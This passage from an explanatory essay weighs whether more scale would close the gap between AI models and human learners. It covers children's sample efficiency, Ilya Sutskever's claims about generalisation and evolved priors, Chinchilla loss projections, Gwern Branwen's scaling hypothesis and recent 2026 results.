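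But bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can gain from its experience. A child who looks at the same kitchen for an hour receives many bytes but little new information. Blind children learn to talk and reason well without any visual data, and Landau and Gleitman found in *Language and Experience* (1985) that they even acquire sensible meanings for words such as "look". When the 2024 BabyLM competition let teams add images to the text, no team beat the organisers' baseline models, though that may only mean that nobody yet knows how to use the images.

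Children can also learn by acting. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, while a model in pretraining has only what people have written about cups. Evolution also gives children some expectations before they start learning. Either advantage could explain part of the difference in sample efficiency, but researchers haven't determined how much.

### Would a hundred times more scale be enough?

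Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, considers generalisation the most fundamental weakness of current models. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

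He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn some things so quickly. At five, he recalls, he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But our ancestors did not write programs or prove theorems. If people learn these quickly too, he argues, the explanation is probably "better machine learning, period" rather than a complicated evolved prior.

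This is a reasonable argument against a prior specific to mathematics. It is weaker against general evolved abilities, such as keeping track of objects or guessing what a teacher means, which can help with subjects our ancestors never encountered. Students also learn from textbooks that generations of teachers have improved. Sutskever himself suggests that evolution gave people a robust "value function", a sense of how well they are doing before anyone tells them. A teenager learning to drive notices a bad turn immediately, while a model trained by reinforcement learning may get a score only at the end of a long task.

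Sutskever also doubts that making everything 100 times bigger would transform what models can do, though he expects it to make a difference. The corrected formula gives some idea of how much. If Chinchilla's developers had used 100 times as much computation, with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, its loss would have fallen from 1.97 to 1.89, and the typical probability it gave to the correct next token would have risen from 13.9 to 15.2 per cent.

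Those who expect scale to suffice think small reductions in loss are important. Gwern Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that a network first learns the easy parts of text, such as spelling and common phrases. More of the remaining errors are then in places where a correct prediction takes reasoning, such as the last line of a detective story, so the network has to learn to reason to reduce them further. This explains how tiny improvements in average loss could bring large improvements in ability. But the reasoning may not extend to unfamiliar cases, because two models with the same loss can behave differently there.

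Progress in 2026 counts against the broadest version of Sutskever's claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Less than a year after the interview, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. But Sutskever's claim also covers experience gained in training, which the number of moves doesn't include. A person with only the experience of an ordinary childhood may still be far more efficient by that measure.

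Astra's success is even less informative about the effect of 100 times more scale, because OpenAI has not published the model's size, and its training and memory features also differ from those of earlier models. Much of its score depended on keeping its memory intact, which adds no parameters. On the older grid puzzles, a tiny recursive network did better than GPT-4o. These improvements fit Sutskever's view that better methods matter more than size, but they don't rule out that a much larger model would improve too.

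Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors spend, and its success depends on ideas mattering more than having the largest computers. He told Patel that he has opinions about which principle of learning is missing but could not discuss them, so outsiders cannot test them. He also said that human neurons may compute more than people think, which would make his task harder.

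His account also changes what a network would have to match. By his standard, people aren't generally intelligent in the sense of already knowing how to do every job. They lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn on the job. He imagines a superintelligent system as an eager 15-year-old who could be sent to become a doctor or a programmer. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can keep new lessons only in its prompt or in stored notes. Making the model larger gives it more to start with, but doesn't let it update its parameters as it works.
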